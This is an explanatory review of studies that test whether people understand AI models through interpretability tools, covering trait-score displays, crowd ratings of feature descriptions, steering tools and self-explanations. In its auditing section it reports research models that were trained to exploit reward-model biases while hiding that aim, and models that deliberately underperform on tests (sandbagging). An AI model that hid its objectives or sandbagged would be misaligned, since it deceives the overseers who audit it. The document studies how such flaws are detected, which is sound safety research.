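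The researchers also simulated conversations to check that messages could change the scores. Messages written to draw out empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66 on average, but messages written to draw out coldness lowered it by only 0.12. Messages written to draw out sycophancy changed the assistant's sycophancy score by only 0.06. The scores alone can't establish whether Llama stayed honest or whether it flattered the simulated user and the score failed to detect it. Such a failure would be a serious fault in a display meant to protect people from flattery.

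People's own ratings give some reason for doubt. In the first session, when nobody had a display, people's ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes with the chatbot than before. The average error against the system prompt's score rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-play persona. Allowing for changes during the chat doesn't reduce the errors much. They were 0.64 and 0.69 against the average score and higher against the last one.

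Karny and colleagues conclude that interacting with a model doesn't help people form an accurate picture of its behaviour. They may be right, since a friendly tone can mislead people and ten minutes is a short time. But we would expect the same results if the scores measured behaviour poorly. Before the chat, a participant's judgement and the score both depend on the wording of one system prompt, so there is good reason for them to agree. After the chat, the participant has also seen the model's replies. If that extra evidence moves people's judgements away from the score, either the judgements or the score could be wrong.

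The 52% figure raises the same question. These people had read the chatbot's instructions and talked to it for ten minutes, yet they could hardly tell which side of zero its scores were on. It would be surprising if people were that bad at telling a respectful chatbot from a toxic one. A misplaced zero point, already a problem in the first study's scores, would produce this result even if people's judgments were good, and so would many scores close to zero.

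Karny and colleagues give a principled reason to trust the activations over the human raters. They argue that a model may have a tendency to give in to the user's biases that isn't visible in its reply. Raters who saw only the text would miss this tendency, and a display should reveal it. This is a good reason to look inside the model, but it makes the scores harder to validate. If a score disagrees with everything a reader can see, it needs a different test, such as whether it predicts that the chatbot will endorse a false claim three messages later. The study didn't test the scores in this way.

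### Scores late in a conversation

The meaning of a trait direction may also change as a conversation goes on. The researchers found and validated the directions using single questions, then used them to score ten-minute chats.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how such readings can go wrong. The researchers found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 model that separated true answers to yes/no questions from false ones. They then had the model process a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness, and tested the direction again on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). For questions on the conversation's topic, the true and false answers had swapped sides. Answers to general science questions mostly stayed where they were. When the model played both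 sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the answers switched back and forth as it changed roles. Stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect.

If something similar happened to the honesty or empathy direction, the updating display would report a change in the chatbot when only the meaning of the score had changed. The risk would be greatest in role-play, where the study found most of its benefit. This is a warning and not a demonstrated fault, because Lampinen and colleagues studied factuality and ethics, not these six traits, and did not test Llama. The effect also depended on size. It was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, weaker in the 12-billion version and slight in the 4-billion version. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

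The display study used a single model with 8 billion parameters, which Karny and colleagues chose because they needed access to its activations and quick replies. The results may not carry over to the much larger chatbots most people use. If the pattern in Gemma holds for other models, fixed trait directions would be less reliable in those larger chatbots.

### Participant P224

One participant's ratings show how much the calibration error depends on the choice of reference. P224 gave the chatbot +10 for empathy, the maximum, but the chatbot's empathy score averaged −0.38. With the rating rescaled to +1, the gap is 1.38, which would give P224 a calibration error of 0.56 even if the other five ratings had matched the scores exactly.

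The study counts this as P224's mistake, and it may have been one. People can take politeness for empathy, and a chatbot can sound warm while ignoring what someone has told it. But there is also a good case that P224 was right. The instructions for the detached replies used to build the empathy direction included "focusing only on facts", so the direction could easily have picked up the difference between emotional and factual conversation as well as the difference between kindness and coldness. Among the individual cases in the paper, the strongly negative empathy scores came from chats about facts or advice. Someone who asks for practical help and gets a patient, considerate answer might well call the chatbot empathetic, even though the score falls because nobody is talking about feelings.

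Deciding whether P224 or the score was right requires a standard independent of both, such as ratings by people who read the replies without seeing the scores. If those raters agreed with P224, a display that led P224 to lower the rating from +10 to −4 would have made the judgment worse while greatly reducing the calibration error.

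## Crowd workers given descriptions of internal features

In the trait-score studies, when a participant disagreed with the reference score, it was hard to tell which was wrong. Studies of feature descriptions mostly avoid this problem because each description is about the activity of a single feature, which researchers can compute for any input. If a participant reads the description "requests for reassurance" and expects the feature to be active on a certain message, the researchers can check whether it is.

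Most of this research uses image models, and some of it describes neurons instead of SAE features. The tests work much the same way for both.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In the usual test, people read a description of a feature and pick the inputs that fit it. Researchers then compare those picks with the inputs that activate the feature. Some studies show people example inputs instead of a description.

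Suppose a feature in the restaurant chatbot is active on 10 of 100 messages, all from users who want reassurance about spending money. Raters sort the 100 messages using two rival descriptions of it (the results are invented):

| | "User asks a question" | "Wants reassurance about money" |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (fits the description, feature active) | 10 | 8 |
| Misses (doesn't fit, feature active) | 0 | 2 |
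| False alarms (fits, feature inactive) | 50 | 4 |
| Correct rejections (doesn't fit, feature inactive) | 40 | 86 |
| Share of active messages that fit | 10/10 = 100% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Share of fitting messages that are active | 10/60 = 17% | 8/12 = 67% |

The second description is clearly better, but many crowd studies would have missed this. They show raters only the inputs on which a neuron is most active and ask how well the description fits them. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of active inputs that the description fits. The vague description has a recall of 100%, compared with 80% for the second. Such a test can't detect the vague description's 50 false alarms, because it includes only messages that activate the feature. "A message in English" would also score 100%.

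Testing only on the strongest activations can also make an overly narrow description look accurate. If the three messages with the highest activations are all about mortgages, "worries about mortgages" fits all three, and the test doesn't show that it misses the other seven messages.

Counting correct answers over all 100 messages wouldn't solve the problem, since a rater who said that no message fits would be right 90 times. Oikarinen and colleagues use the correlation between the raters' answers and the activations instead. When a feature is simply on or off, the correlation is:

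(hits × correct rejections − misses × false alarms) ÷ √(fitting × non-fitting × active × inactive)

For the vague description, this gives (10 × 40 − 0 × 50) ÷ √(60 × 40 × 10 × 90) = 400 ÷ 1,470 = 0.27. The better description scores 0.70. A rater who always gives the same answer gets no credit. Real activations also differ in strength, so in practice the strong ones count for more.

Language models now do most of this scoring. Bills and colleagues (2023), who labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL, had a language model write each description from passages that activated the neuron. A language model then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue that human judgement remains the gold standard and that AI scores are valid only as far as they agree with it. Human studies therefore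 now serve partly to check automated scoring.

### A thousand descriptions of neurons

The 2026 version of *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, is the largest recent comparison. It covers 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, with every neuron described by five methods, for a total of 1,000 descriptions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a description and ticked whichever of 15 images contained what it described. Each description was tested on 180 images, and three workers judged each image.

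The team had to choose those 180 images carefully. Having workers label all 50,000 images in the full set would have cost about $600 per description, and a random sample would have been nearly useless for rare things. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a mountain goat, a random sample of 180 will contain 0.18 of them on average, and usually none.

The researchers used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to predict which images contained the concept. They then picked images more often when both the prediction and the neuron's activation were far from average, since these images affect the correlation most. To keep the estimate of the correlation unbiased, they gave each image less weight the more likely it was to be picked, so an image 20 times as likely to be picked as in a random draw counted one-twentieth as much. This sampling method cut the number of images needed by a factor of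 about 13.

The workers were also wrong about 23% of the time. If 5% of images contain the concept, the figure the team used, and two of three workers tick an image, the probability that it contains the concept is only 15%, although a majority vote would count it as present. The chance that an image has the concept and gets those votes is 0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 = 0.0068, and the chance that it lacks the concept and gets them is 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77 = 0.0387, which gives 0.0068 ÷ (0.0068 + 0.0387), or 15%. Three ticks out of three would raise the probability to 66%. Weighting votes this way reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 3, and with both techniques the whole study cost $2,160.

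The researchers also ran a version of this calculation that replaced the flat 5% with SigLIP's own guess for each image. The correlations below are averages over the two image models, with both versions shown:

| Method | Where the description comes from | Workers only | Workers plus SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | The concept that best fits the whole range of activations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
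| CLIP-Dissect | A concept matched by an image-text model | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models, working from the top images | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| INVERT | The image set's own category labels | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | A language-model agent that can also create and edit test images | 0.072 | 0.112 |

Linear Explanations came first in both columns. On the workers' ratings alone, though, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant for either image model (p = .060 and p = .43), as the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports. Adding SigLIP made the lead significant for both and about four times as large. I would trust that less than the paper does

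Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its descriptions, so a scorer that also uses SigLIP may make the same mistakes. In the workers-only column, which avoids this problem, Linear Explanations still beat the two methods based on language models.

Those two methods look mainly at the images with the highest activations, and Oikarinen and colleagues think this makes their descriptions too specific. Relying on top activations can therefore bias how a description is written as well as how it is tested. The language-model methods were also erratic. MAIA produced the best description of one neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but for others it returned "Undetermined Selectivity".

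Even the winning scores are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Workers' errors lower the figure, as do neurons that no single description fits, such as one that is active for both trains and invertebrates. A neuron that seemed to be active only for ibex and mountain goats scored above 0.5. SAE features, which are meant to be more like the goat neuron, might do better, but the study didn't include any.

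The workers only had to say whether a picture contained something, such as a goat, not predict an activation. Software can also do this task. In the team's validation tests, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description, and the main study collected only 540. Those tests used neurons with clear image categories, which probably suits SigLIP. The scores are good evidence about which descriptions are accurate, but the workers could have done the task just as well without knowing that a neural network was involved.

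### Finding the odd one out

A low score can mean that the feature has no coherent meaning or that someone described it badly. Paulo and Belrose separated these two possibilities by leaving out the description. They showed participants five short passages, four of which activated the same SAE feature, and asked them to find the intruder that didn't. They highlighted the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. For example, if the highlighted words are "kg", "tons", "days" and "g" in four passages and "walking" in the fifth, participants can identify the fifth as the intruder without anyone having to describe the feature as "units of measurement".

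People picked the intruder out of five passages 64% of the time across 105 features from a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing. When the other four passages came from the top tenth of a feature's activations, accuracy rose to 78%, so a study that used only those passages would have made the features look clearer than they are. People scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

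Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores ranked the features in much the same order as the human scores did (rank correlation 0.83). It scored somewhat lower than people on most features. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, got 27% right and its scores matched the human ranking less closely (0.52), so the results depend on which model is used as the judge.

Agreement between AI and human scores also depended on the task. In one common automated test, an AI reads a feature's description and decides whether a passage activates the feature. Scores on that test correlated at 0.48 with the human odd-one-out scores. The correlation was 0.77 when the AI judged a single highlighted word instead of a whole passage. An AI score can therefore substitute quite well for a human score on the same task, but much less well when the tasks differ.

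The human participants were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who had spent a long time with features like these, so other people might do worse. The two agreed closely (0.87) on a subset of 40 features, but they saw only three to five sets of passages for each feature.

An older medical study suggests that 20% may also be too low a bar. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) examined a model that assigns billing codes to clinical notes. The model sometimes relied on words that looked irrelevant, such as "and" for a wound infection, and the study used sparse autoencoders to look for medical meaning in the activations for those words. A physician and a medical trainee then saw four of a feature's top tokens in context, along with one unrelated token, and tried to pick the unrelated one.

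They picked correctly 49% of the time for one type of sparse autoencoder, 56% for another, and 44% for a random encoder, which had learned nothing. Similar words have similar activations, so even an arbitrary direction tends to pick out words that go together. With 100 trials per method, the 12-point gap between the better autoencoder and the random encoder could be due to chance (p is about .09). Paulo and Belrose report no such baseline for their participants, so it's unclear how much of the participants' 64% comes from what the autoencoders learned. The two clinicians in the medical study also didn't have to predict which code the model would assign, which is what a hospital would want to know.

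### Predicting where a feature is active

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) gave participants a more demanding task in three online experiments with 481 people, reported in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. Participants had to recognise a pattern shared by the images that most activated a component, then find the same pattern in new images. They did this more reliably for features from methods such as sparse autoencoders than for neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This is the best direct evidence that splitting activations into features makes the components easier for people to understand, although it also relies on the strongest activations.

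In their newer protocol, from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), participants predict where in a new image a feature will be active. They see a picture representing the feature, along with maps of the image regions that matter to it, but no phrase describing it. This comes closer to testing understanding than the task of ticking goats does, because participants have to apply what they learned about the feature to a new image.

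People did better with features from models trained on labelled images than with features from models trained without labels or from large general-purpose models. Agreement with people about which broad kinds of things belong together better predicted how clear a model's features were than fine-grained agreement with human similarity judgements. Fine-grained agreement didn't predict clarity, but it was high for every model and varied too little to predict much.

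### Predicting the model's choice

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry went further in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) by having people predict a model's output. They worked with an image classifier whose last layer scores how strongly an image belongs to a class, such as "quill", by adding up 2,048 weighted features. They replaced this dense layer with a sparse one that used about 39 features per class.

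Mechanical Turk workers then saw five features that the model used for one class, each with a number for its importance. The features appeared as synthetic images designed to activate them as strongly as possible, not as written descriptions. Workers didn't know the class. They chose which of three photographs best matched the patterns in these images, and they were right if the model had given that photograph the highest probability for the class.

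| | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Model's preferred photograph belonged to the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Model's preferred photograph belonged to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Workers would choose correctly 33.3% of the time by guessing. With the sparse layer, they achieved about 45% of the possible improvement over guessing, and with the dense layer they achieved almost none. The last row matters most because recognising a quill doesn't help when the model's top choice for "quill" is a photograph of something else. A worker then has to go by what the model responds to, perhaps a feathery texture or a glass bottle. Workers still chose correctly 57% of the time.

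These percentages are for group answers, each decided by a confidence-weighted majority vote of up to five workers, so a typical individual probably did worse than 63%.

Both groups of tasks came with features, so the study compared two models and had no group of people without an explanation. Still, workers scored near chance on the dense layer, so they probably couldn't have found the right photograph from the photographs alone. The result also depends heavily on the model, since the same kind of explanation that worked for the sparse layer was almost worthless for the dense one. Five features are a fair share of 39 but a tiny share of 2,048.

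A chatbot is a harder case than either, because it has no final step that adds up a few dozen features in a way a person could follow. Paulo and Belrose recall that they once tried to replace the real activations of a model's features with activations predicted from descriptions. If the descriptions had captured the features well enough, the model should have kept working almost normally, but the results were mostly negative. So descriptions that each seem reasonable can still leave out much of what the model needs to produce its output.

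Oikarinen and colleagues note that their test covers how an input affects a neuron and not how the neuron affects the output, a gap that better descriptions of this kind wouldn't close. None of these studies had people use written feature descriptions to predict a model's output, so it is unknown whether such descriptions help with that.

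## Specialists searching a model for flaws

Someone searching a model for flaws can use much weaker explanations than someone who has to predict its output. The search still succeeds if nine out of ten feature descriptions lead nowhere but the tenth suggests a question that exposes the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, similarly describes techniques that offer little certainty as probably good enough for debugging, because they serve to suggest hypotheses that a skilled user then checks.

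*Position* (2025) similarly argues that sparse autoencoders may do poorly at acting on concepts researchers already know but are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. If explanations read from activations help people at all, they are likely to help in searching for an unknown flaw.

### The blind audit of 2025

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

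The flaw in this game came from the way developers train chatbots. They often train a chatbot to write replies that get high scores from a second model, called a reward model. Reward models have biases, and one that overrated chocolate could teach a chatbot to put it in every recipe. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit known biases of this sort, an aim they called reward model sycophancy, and not to reveal that aim.

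The auditing teams ran behavioural tests, used interpretability tools and analysed training data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*, which Marks co-wrote, that three of the four teams found the aim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without those samples failed. Both accounts are short and second-hand, and neither shows how much the interpretability tools contributed.

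### Activations or training data?

Together, the two accounts imply that all three successful teams had the training data, so no team in the game found the aim by reading activations without also having that data.

The failed team's result is also weak evidence. If the team had no access to the model's internals, it lacked both the internals and the data, and either gap could explain the failure. If it did have access, the result shows only that activations without data weren't enough for one team on one model.

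To isolate the effect of the explanations, Marks and colleagues would have needed two teams with the same training samples, time and freedom to question the model, and only one team would also have received feature descriptions. Any difference between the teams' results would then come from the descriptions, skill or luck. A second pair of teams, set up the same way but without training data, would show whether descriptions can make up for missing data. That comparison matters most to outside auditors, who may never see a company's training data.

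With only four teams, the results could owe a lot to luck, and even the evidence that training data mattered is weak. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as a bad first guess, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data.

To test whether feature descriptions help, researchers would need something like four teams with descriptions and four without. If four of the eight teams would succeed either way, the chance that those four are the ones with descriptions is 1 in 70. With three teams on each side and three successes, the chance is 1 in 20, and with two on each side and two successes, it is 1 in 6.

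Teams like this are hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that audit games with human players depend on auditors being available, and that auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer. Partly for these reasons, researchers have since had AI agents repeat the audit.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report a related game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where the hidden flaw was that a model deliberately did badly on tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, seeing only the inputs and outputs was not enough to identify these models. This is a reason to give auditors more help, but that help could equally be training data, permission to retrain the model, or a reading of its activations.

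A planted flaw may also be unusually easy to see in a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its representations, whereas a flaw that develops over ordinary training may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also tests tools on planted behaviours and says it is unclear whether the gains carry over to natural ones.

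Measuring time instead of success allows a finer comparison, because two teams that both find a flaw can differ in speed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recounts that Ziegler and colleagues (2022) timed searches for inputs that make a model fail, and found that highlighting the words with the most influence on the model's output could cut the search time by 35%. Highlights show which words to change but not what the model represents, so they are only a loose proxy for feature descriptions. Still, the result suggests that information about a model's workings can speed up a search even when it explains very little.

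### Eight engineers debugging an image model

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied practitioners who could both inspect and change a model's features. Their tool combines SAE features with activation steering, which means making a feature more or less active and rerunning the model. The model was CLIP, which matches images to text and can classify an image by picking the best-matching label.

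For each image, the tool ranks features by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to the model's score for a label:

attribution = activation × change in the score per unit of activation

In one example, CLIP labels an image "nurse" where "doctor" would be right. A feature with the description "woman" has an activation of 3.3 and an attribution of 7.1, so each unit of activation adds about 2.15 to the score. If the score depended on the feature in a straight line, switching the feature off would lower the score by 7.1. The real relationship may not be a straight line, and steering lets the user find out. A slider running from −1 to 1 sets the new activation:

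new activation = old activation × (1 + slider)

At −1 the "woman" feature drops from 3.3 to 0, and at 1 it doubles to 6.6.

The participants were eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used steering. In sessions of about 40 minutes, each investigated two known flaws, always in the same order. In the first, words written across an image override what the image shows. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifts the predicted job towards one of lower status. The correct label was on screen throughout. For each flaw, participants began with only the attributions, descriptions and example images, and got the sliders once they started to form a hypothesis or stopped making progress.

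| | Written words | Gender and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the flaw | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction by steering | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average attempts needed | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Labarta and colleagues counted outcomes as well as collecting opinions, but they had no control group. All participants had the explanations, and all had the sliders in the second phase. Because steering always came second, any improvement it seemed to bring could be due to practice, as the researchers acknowledge. Practice could also explain why the second flaw took fewer attempts.

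The flaws were also visible in the images themselves. For example, a person who sees the wrong word written across a picture of a banana can probably guess what went wrong without a feature description. One participant asked for a case they "genuinely could not figure out on their own". The high recognition rates are therefore weak evidence that the explanations helped.

The perfect record on corrections is even weaker evidence of understanding, because participants made 3 of the 16 corrections without identifying the responsible feature. One participant fixed the written-words case on the fourth attempt without recognising the flaw. Another fixed the gender case without identifying the responsible feature, despite being the only participant who understood what the slider did to a feature. The screen showed the correct answer and listed the features by their contribution to the wrong answer,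 so a participant could work down the list, switching features off until the prediction changed.

A correction on one image may not carry over to others. Three participants raised this concern, and one of them wanted results on a full test set before trusting the method.

Seven of the eight people interviewed valued the example images that showed what activated a feature, but four found the written descriptions confusing. The tool had picked each description automatically by finding the text that best matched the images that activated the feature most strongly. This method has the same bias towards top activations that affected the crowd studies.

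### Five students exploring a news classifier

Labarta and colleagues chose flaws they already knew about, whereas Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini asked people to look for whatever they could find (*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Their tool, SAEfarer, displays the features of a language model that sorts text into categories. In the main test, the model sorted news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

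The sparse autoencoder had 6,144 features, too many to read through, so SAEfarer lets the user choose a type of mistake, such as science articles that the model classifies as Business. It then ranks the features by how often that mistake occurs among the articles that activate them.

The features have no written descriptions, so the user reads short snippets in which a feature is active and works out what they have in common, such as sports statistics or hostages. The user can also type in new text to see whether it activates the feature, but can't steer the model.

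Ranking so many features by error rate will produce some false leads. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of articles wrong, and 1,000 rare features are each active on only five articles. By chance, about nine of those features would have errors on at least three of their five articles, which would put them near the top of the list. SAEfarer shows how often each feature is active, so a careful user could discount the rare ones. Kerrigan and colleagues also warn that the rankings show only correlation, so a feature that is often active on misclassified articles may not have contributed to the errors.

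Five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability and were familiar with sparse autoencoders tried SAEfarer. After a tutorial and practice questions, they had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier, with suggestions such as looking for features that correlate with mistakes. The study had no control condition, and Kerrigan and colleagues don't report how many flaws the students found. They report interviews and a usability questionnaire, on which the tool averaged 79 out of 100, conventionally a "good" score. These results are evidence that experts liked using the tool, but not that it helped them find more flaws than reading a list of misclassified articles would have.

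The interviews are more useful for showing what makes an auditor's work difficult. Some students found features that went with many errors but couldn't tell whether they had found a flaw in the model, because the confusion looked reasonable and the snippets were too short to show whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. When a user copied a snippet into the test box, the feature didn't always respond as it had in the original article, because words outside the snippet had influenced it. One student thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

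Top activations can mislead here too. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature whose strongest examples all concern nuclear weapons, but whose weaker ones include troop deployments, a planned attack and a threat from Pakistan.

### Can changing a feature correct a misleading label?

Users need a way to check a label, because an explanation can look right and have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with images that highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relies on. For some methods, the highlighting looked much the same even after they randomised the weights in some of the classifier's layers.

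Steering seems to offer a better check, since it shows how changing a feature affects the model's output. All eight participants in the CLIP study changed a feature and used the result to judge an idea about the model, and six had stated the idea beforehand. One said the corrected prediction was "a proof for the hypothesis".

But the hypothesis was both that the feature contributed to the wrong answer and that it responds to written text. Switching the feature off tests only the first part. Suppose the feature labelled "woman" actually responds to long hair. Switching it off could still change the model's answer from "nurse" to "doctor", and the participant would become more confident in the wrong label. Showing the model a photograph of a long-haired man would expose the mistake without any steering.

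*ConceptViz* (2025) presents a tool for searching a language model's features by topic. An expert demonstrating the tool chose a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". A chart comparing the description with the feature's activity showed one text that activated the feature strongly but had little to do with the description, because "plant" there meant a factory. The expert concluded that the feature responds mainly to the word "plant", though it is also associated with vegetation.

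The expert then steered the feature while the model continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. Turning the feature up produced more botanical words, and turning it down produced fewer. This result matched the original description and gave no hint of factories.

The second demonstration was similar. A feature associated with heroic films responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user learned this by typing in names and watching the activations, not by steering.

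Steering is better at correcting a wrong guess about how a feature affects the output. Suppose a designer sees that "requests for reassurance" is active in the restaurant chatbot and assumes it causes the flattery. If turning the feature up makes the chatbot more cautious, the designer has the effect backwards, and example messages would not have shown that.

Steering results can mislead. Labarta and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 10 to 15% of SAE features in CLIP could be meaningfully steered, so a feature's label may be right even when steering it has no effect. In a study of 190 people by Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2025), *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, participants could perceive emotions that steering had added to a model's text, but steering beyond a certain strength made the text less coherent. When Sheshadri and colleagues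 steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the AI agents auditing them to follow false leads.

Users' high ratings for steering don't show that it helps them catch bad labels. In the ConceptViz study, 12 computer science students used the tool first to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then to explore a topic of their own. They rated the steering display 4.58 out of 5 on average for letting them observe a feature's effect on the output. The study had no control group and didn't report how many students found the right feature.

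A direct test would give participants some labels that the researchers know are wrong, then compare how many errors they catch by steering with how many they catch by looking at examples. None of the three tool studies did this. The closest is the plant demonstration, a single expert's session in which an example revealed the error but steering did not.

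## A comparison case: explanations the model writes about itself

None of the studies discussed so far measured both how well people predicted a language model's answers and how confident those same people were in their predictions. The trait-score studies came closest, but they compared ratings with reference scores and asked about predictive ability only in general terms. Hong and Roth, of the University of Vienna, measured both accuracy and confidence in an experiment from January 2026.

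GPT-4 wrote these explanations about itself, so the results can't show whether activations contain anything useful, but they can show how people use a fluent paragraph about a model's reasons. Reading a verbaliser's description of an activation is much the same task, because the reader also has to work out which parts, if any, bear on what the model will do next.

### Two passes through the same questions

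The questions came from StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. In one example, GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants then had to predict its answer to a follow-up question, which asked whether the Oscars could replace the pins if they were modified to the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

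For each follow-up, participants chose yes or no, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They couldn't answer "don't know". The instructions stressed that they should guess the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

In the second phase, participants saw the same questions again, now with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The explanation for the Oscars mentioned their different shapes and weights, a problem the follow-up removes. It also said that using them as pins would probably damage them and disrupt the game, which the follow-up doesn't rule out. A reader still has to guess which of these reasons affected GPT-4's answer.

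The 28 participants were student volunteers, from bachelor's to PhD level. Most used language models heavily in their work, but only two reported in-depth knowledge of explainable AI.

People's average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, while their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634. Confidence rose by about 65% of the distance to the top of its scale (1.17 ÷ 1.79), and accuracy by about 5% of the possible gain (0.020 ÷ 0.386). The two scales are not exactly comparable, but people clearly felt that the explanations had told them a lot, even though their predictions hardly improved.

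### Which questions became easier

Language models wrote three of the seven sets of follow-ups. Their instructions were to write a question whose answer they could confidently guess from the first answer. The other four sets altered the original question in a particular way:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
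| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reverses a condition | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Adds context | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Swaps a word | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Uses a stronger or weaker word ("most" for "all") | 82% | 84% | +2 |

Each row covers 100 questions, so every change has a margin of error of 10 to 14 points, and the order of the rows means little. In total, the number of correct answers rose by 16 out of 400 on the altered questions and fell by 1 out of 300 on the model-written ones.

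The 36% is more striking than any of the changes, because random guessing would have scored 50%. These questions added a condition meant to reverse the correct answer, such as the Sea of Japan being 4,000 metres higher in a question about whether Mount Fuji would stick out of it. The instructions also suggested that opposite conditions would lead to opposite answers. But in the full set of such questions, the models changed their answer only 53% of the time. Participants may have predicted GPT-4's answers wrongly because they reasoned correctly about the world. The explanations helped little, and people still scored below chance after reading them.

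### What participants did with the explanations

Participants' written reasons suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that was also needed to answer the follow-up question. One participant read that programmes such as the National School Lunch Program provide free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and applied this to a follow-up about who is guaranteed lunch at school.

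Other explanations confirmed what people already thought. When the follow-up was nearly a paraphrase of the original question, participants had usually predicted the same answer the first time. For example, an explanation that the National Zoo in Washington doesn't currently house harbour seals gave one participant more support for an earlier guess. Such explanations could raise confidence without changing any predictions, and the added confidence was justified if the guess was right.

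When the follow-up changed a crucial condition, the explanation often didn't cover the change. GPT-4 had written that something would hold "if all conditions align", and a participant couldn't tell whether it would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 after the conditions changed.

Participants also sometimes abandoned a correct first guess because the explanation included a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant concluded that GPT-4 would answer that police officers' work is dangerous. This kind of error is hard to guard against because the inference is reasonable given the text.

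Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations and didn't count how often each pattern occurred. If explanations corrected 60 predictions and made 46 correct ones wrong, for example, they would matter a great deal to individual users even though the average barely changed.

Earlier work also found that convincing explanations are not necessarily informative. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked people to infer a model's answers to new questions from its explanations, and to rate how plausible each explanation was. Plausibility had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the inferences were right. People did follow the explanations, so bad ones misled them. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, only 38% of people's inferences matched its behaviour, compared with 83% for its normal explanations.

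### How certain is a gain of two points?

A rough interval shows how little the two-point gain can establish. If each phase had 700 independent judgements, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.614 × 0.386 ÷ 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 ÷ 700) = 0.026

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from −3 to +7. The explanations may have noticeably improved people's performance, had no effect or made it slightly worse.

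The predictions were not independent, though, because the same people answered the same questions twice. This makes the comparison more precise if few predictions changed. A two-point gain is a net 14 extra correct predictions. If only 40 predictions changed, 27 for the better and 13 for the worse, the gain would be significant (p is about .04). If 100 changed, 57 for the better and 43 for the worse, it would not be. The published results give only net accuracy, not the number of predictions that changed.

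On the other hand, each participant answered many questions, and some people are better at this than others, which makes the gain less certain. In a similar before-and-after experiment, Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) allowed for this by resampling both participants and questions. Its tests with altered inputs had margins of 8 to 12 points, from roughly 180 to 290 responses per method. Scaled to 700 responses, those margins would be about 4 to 6 points, so 5 is a sensible guess here.

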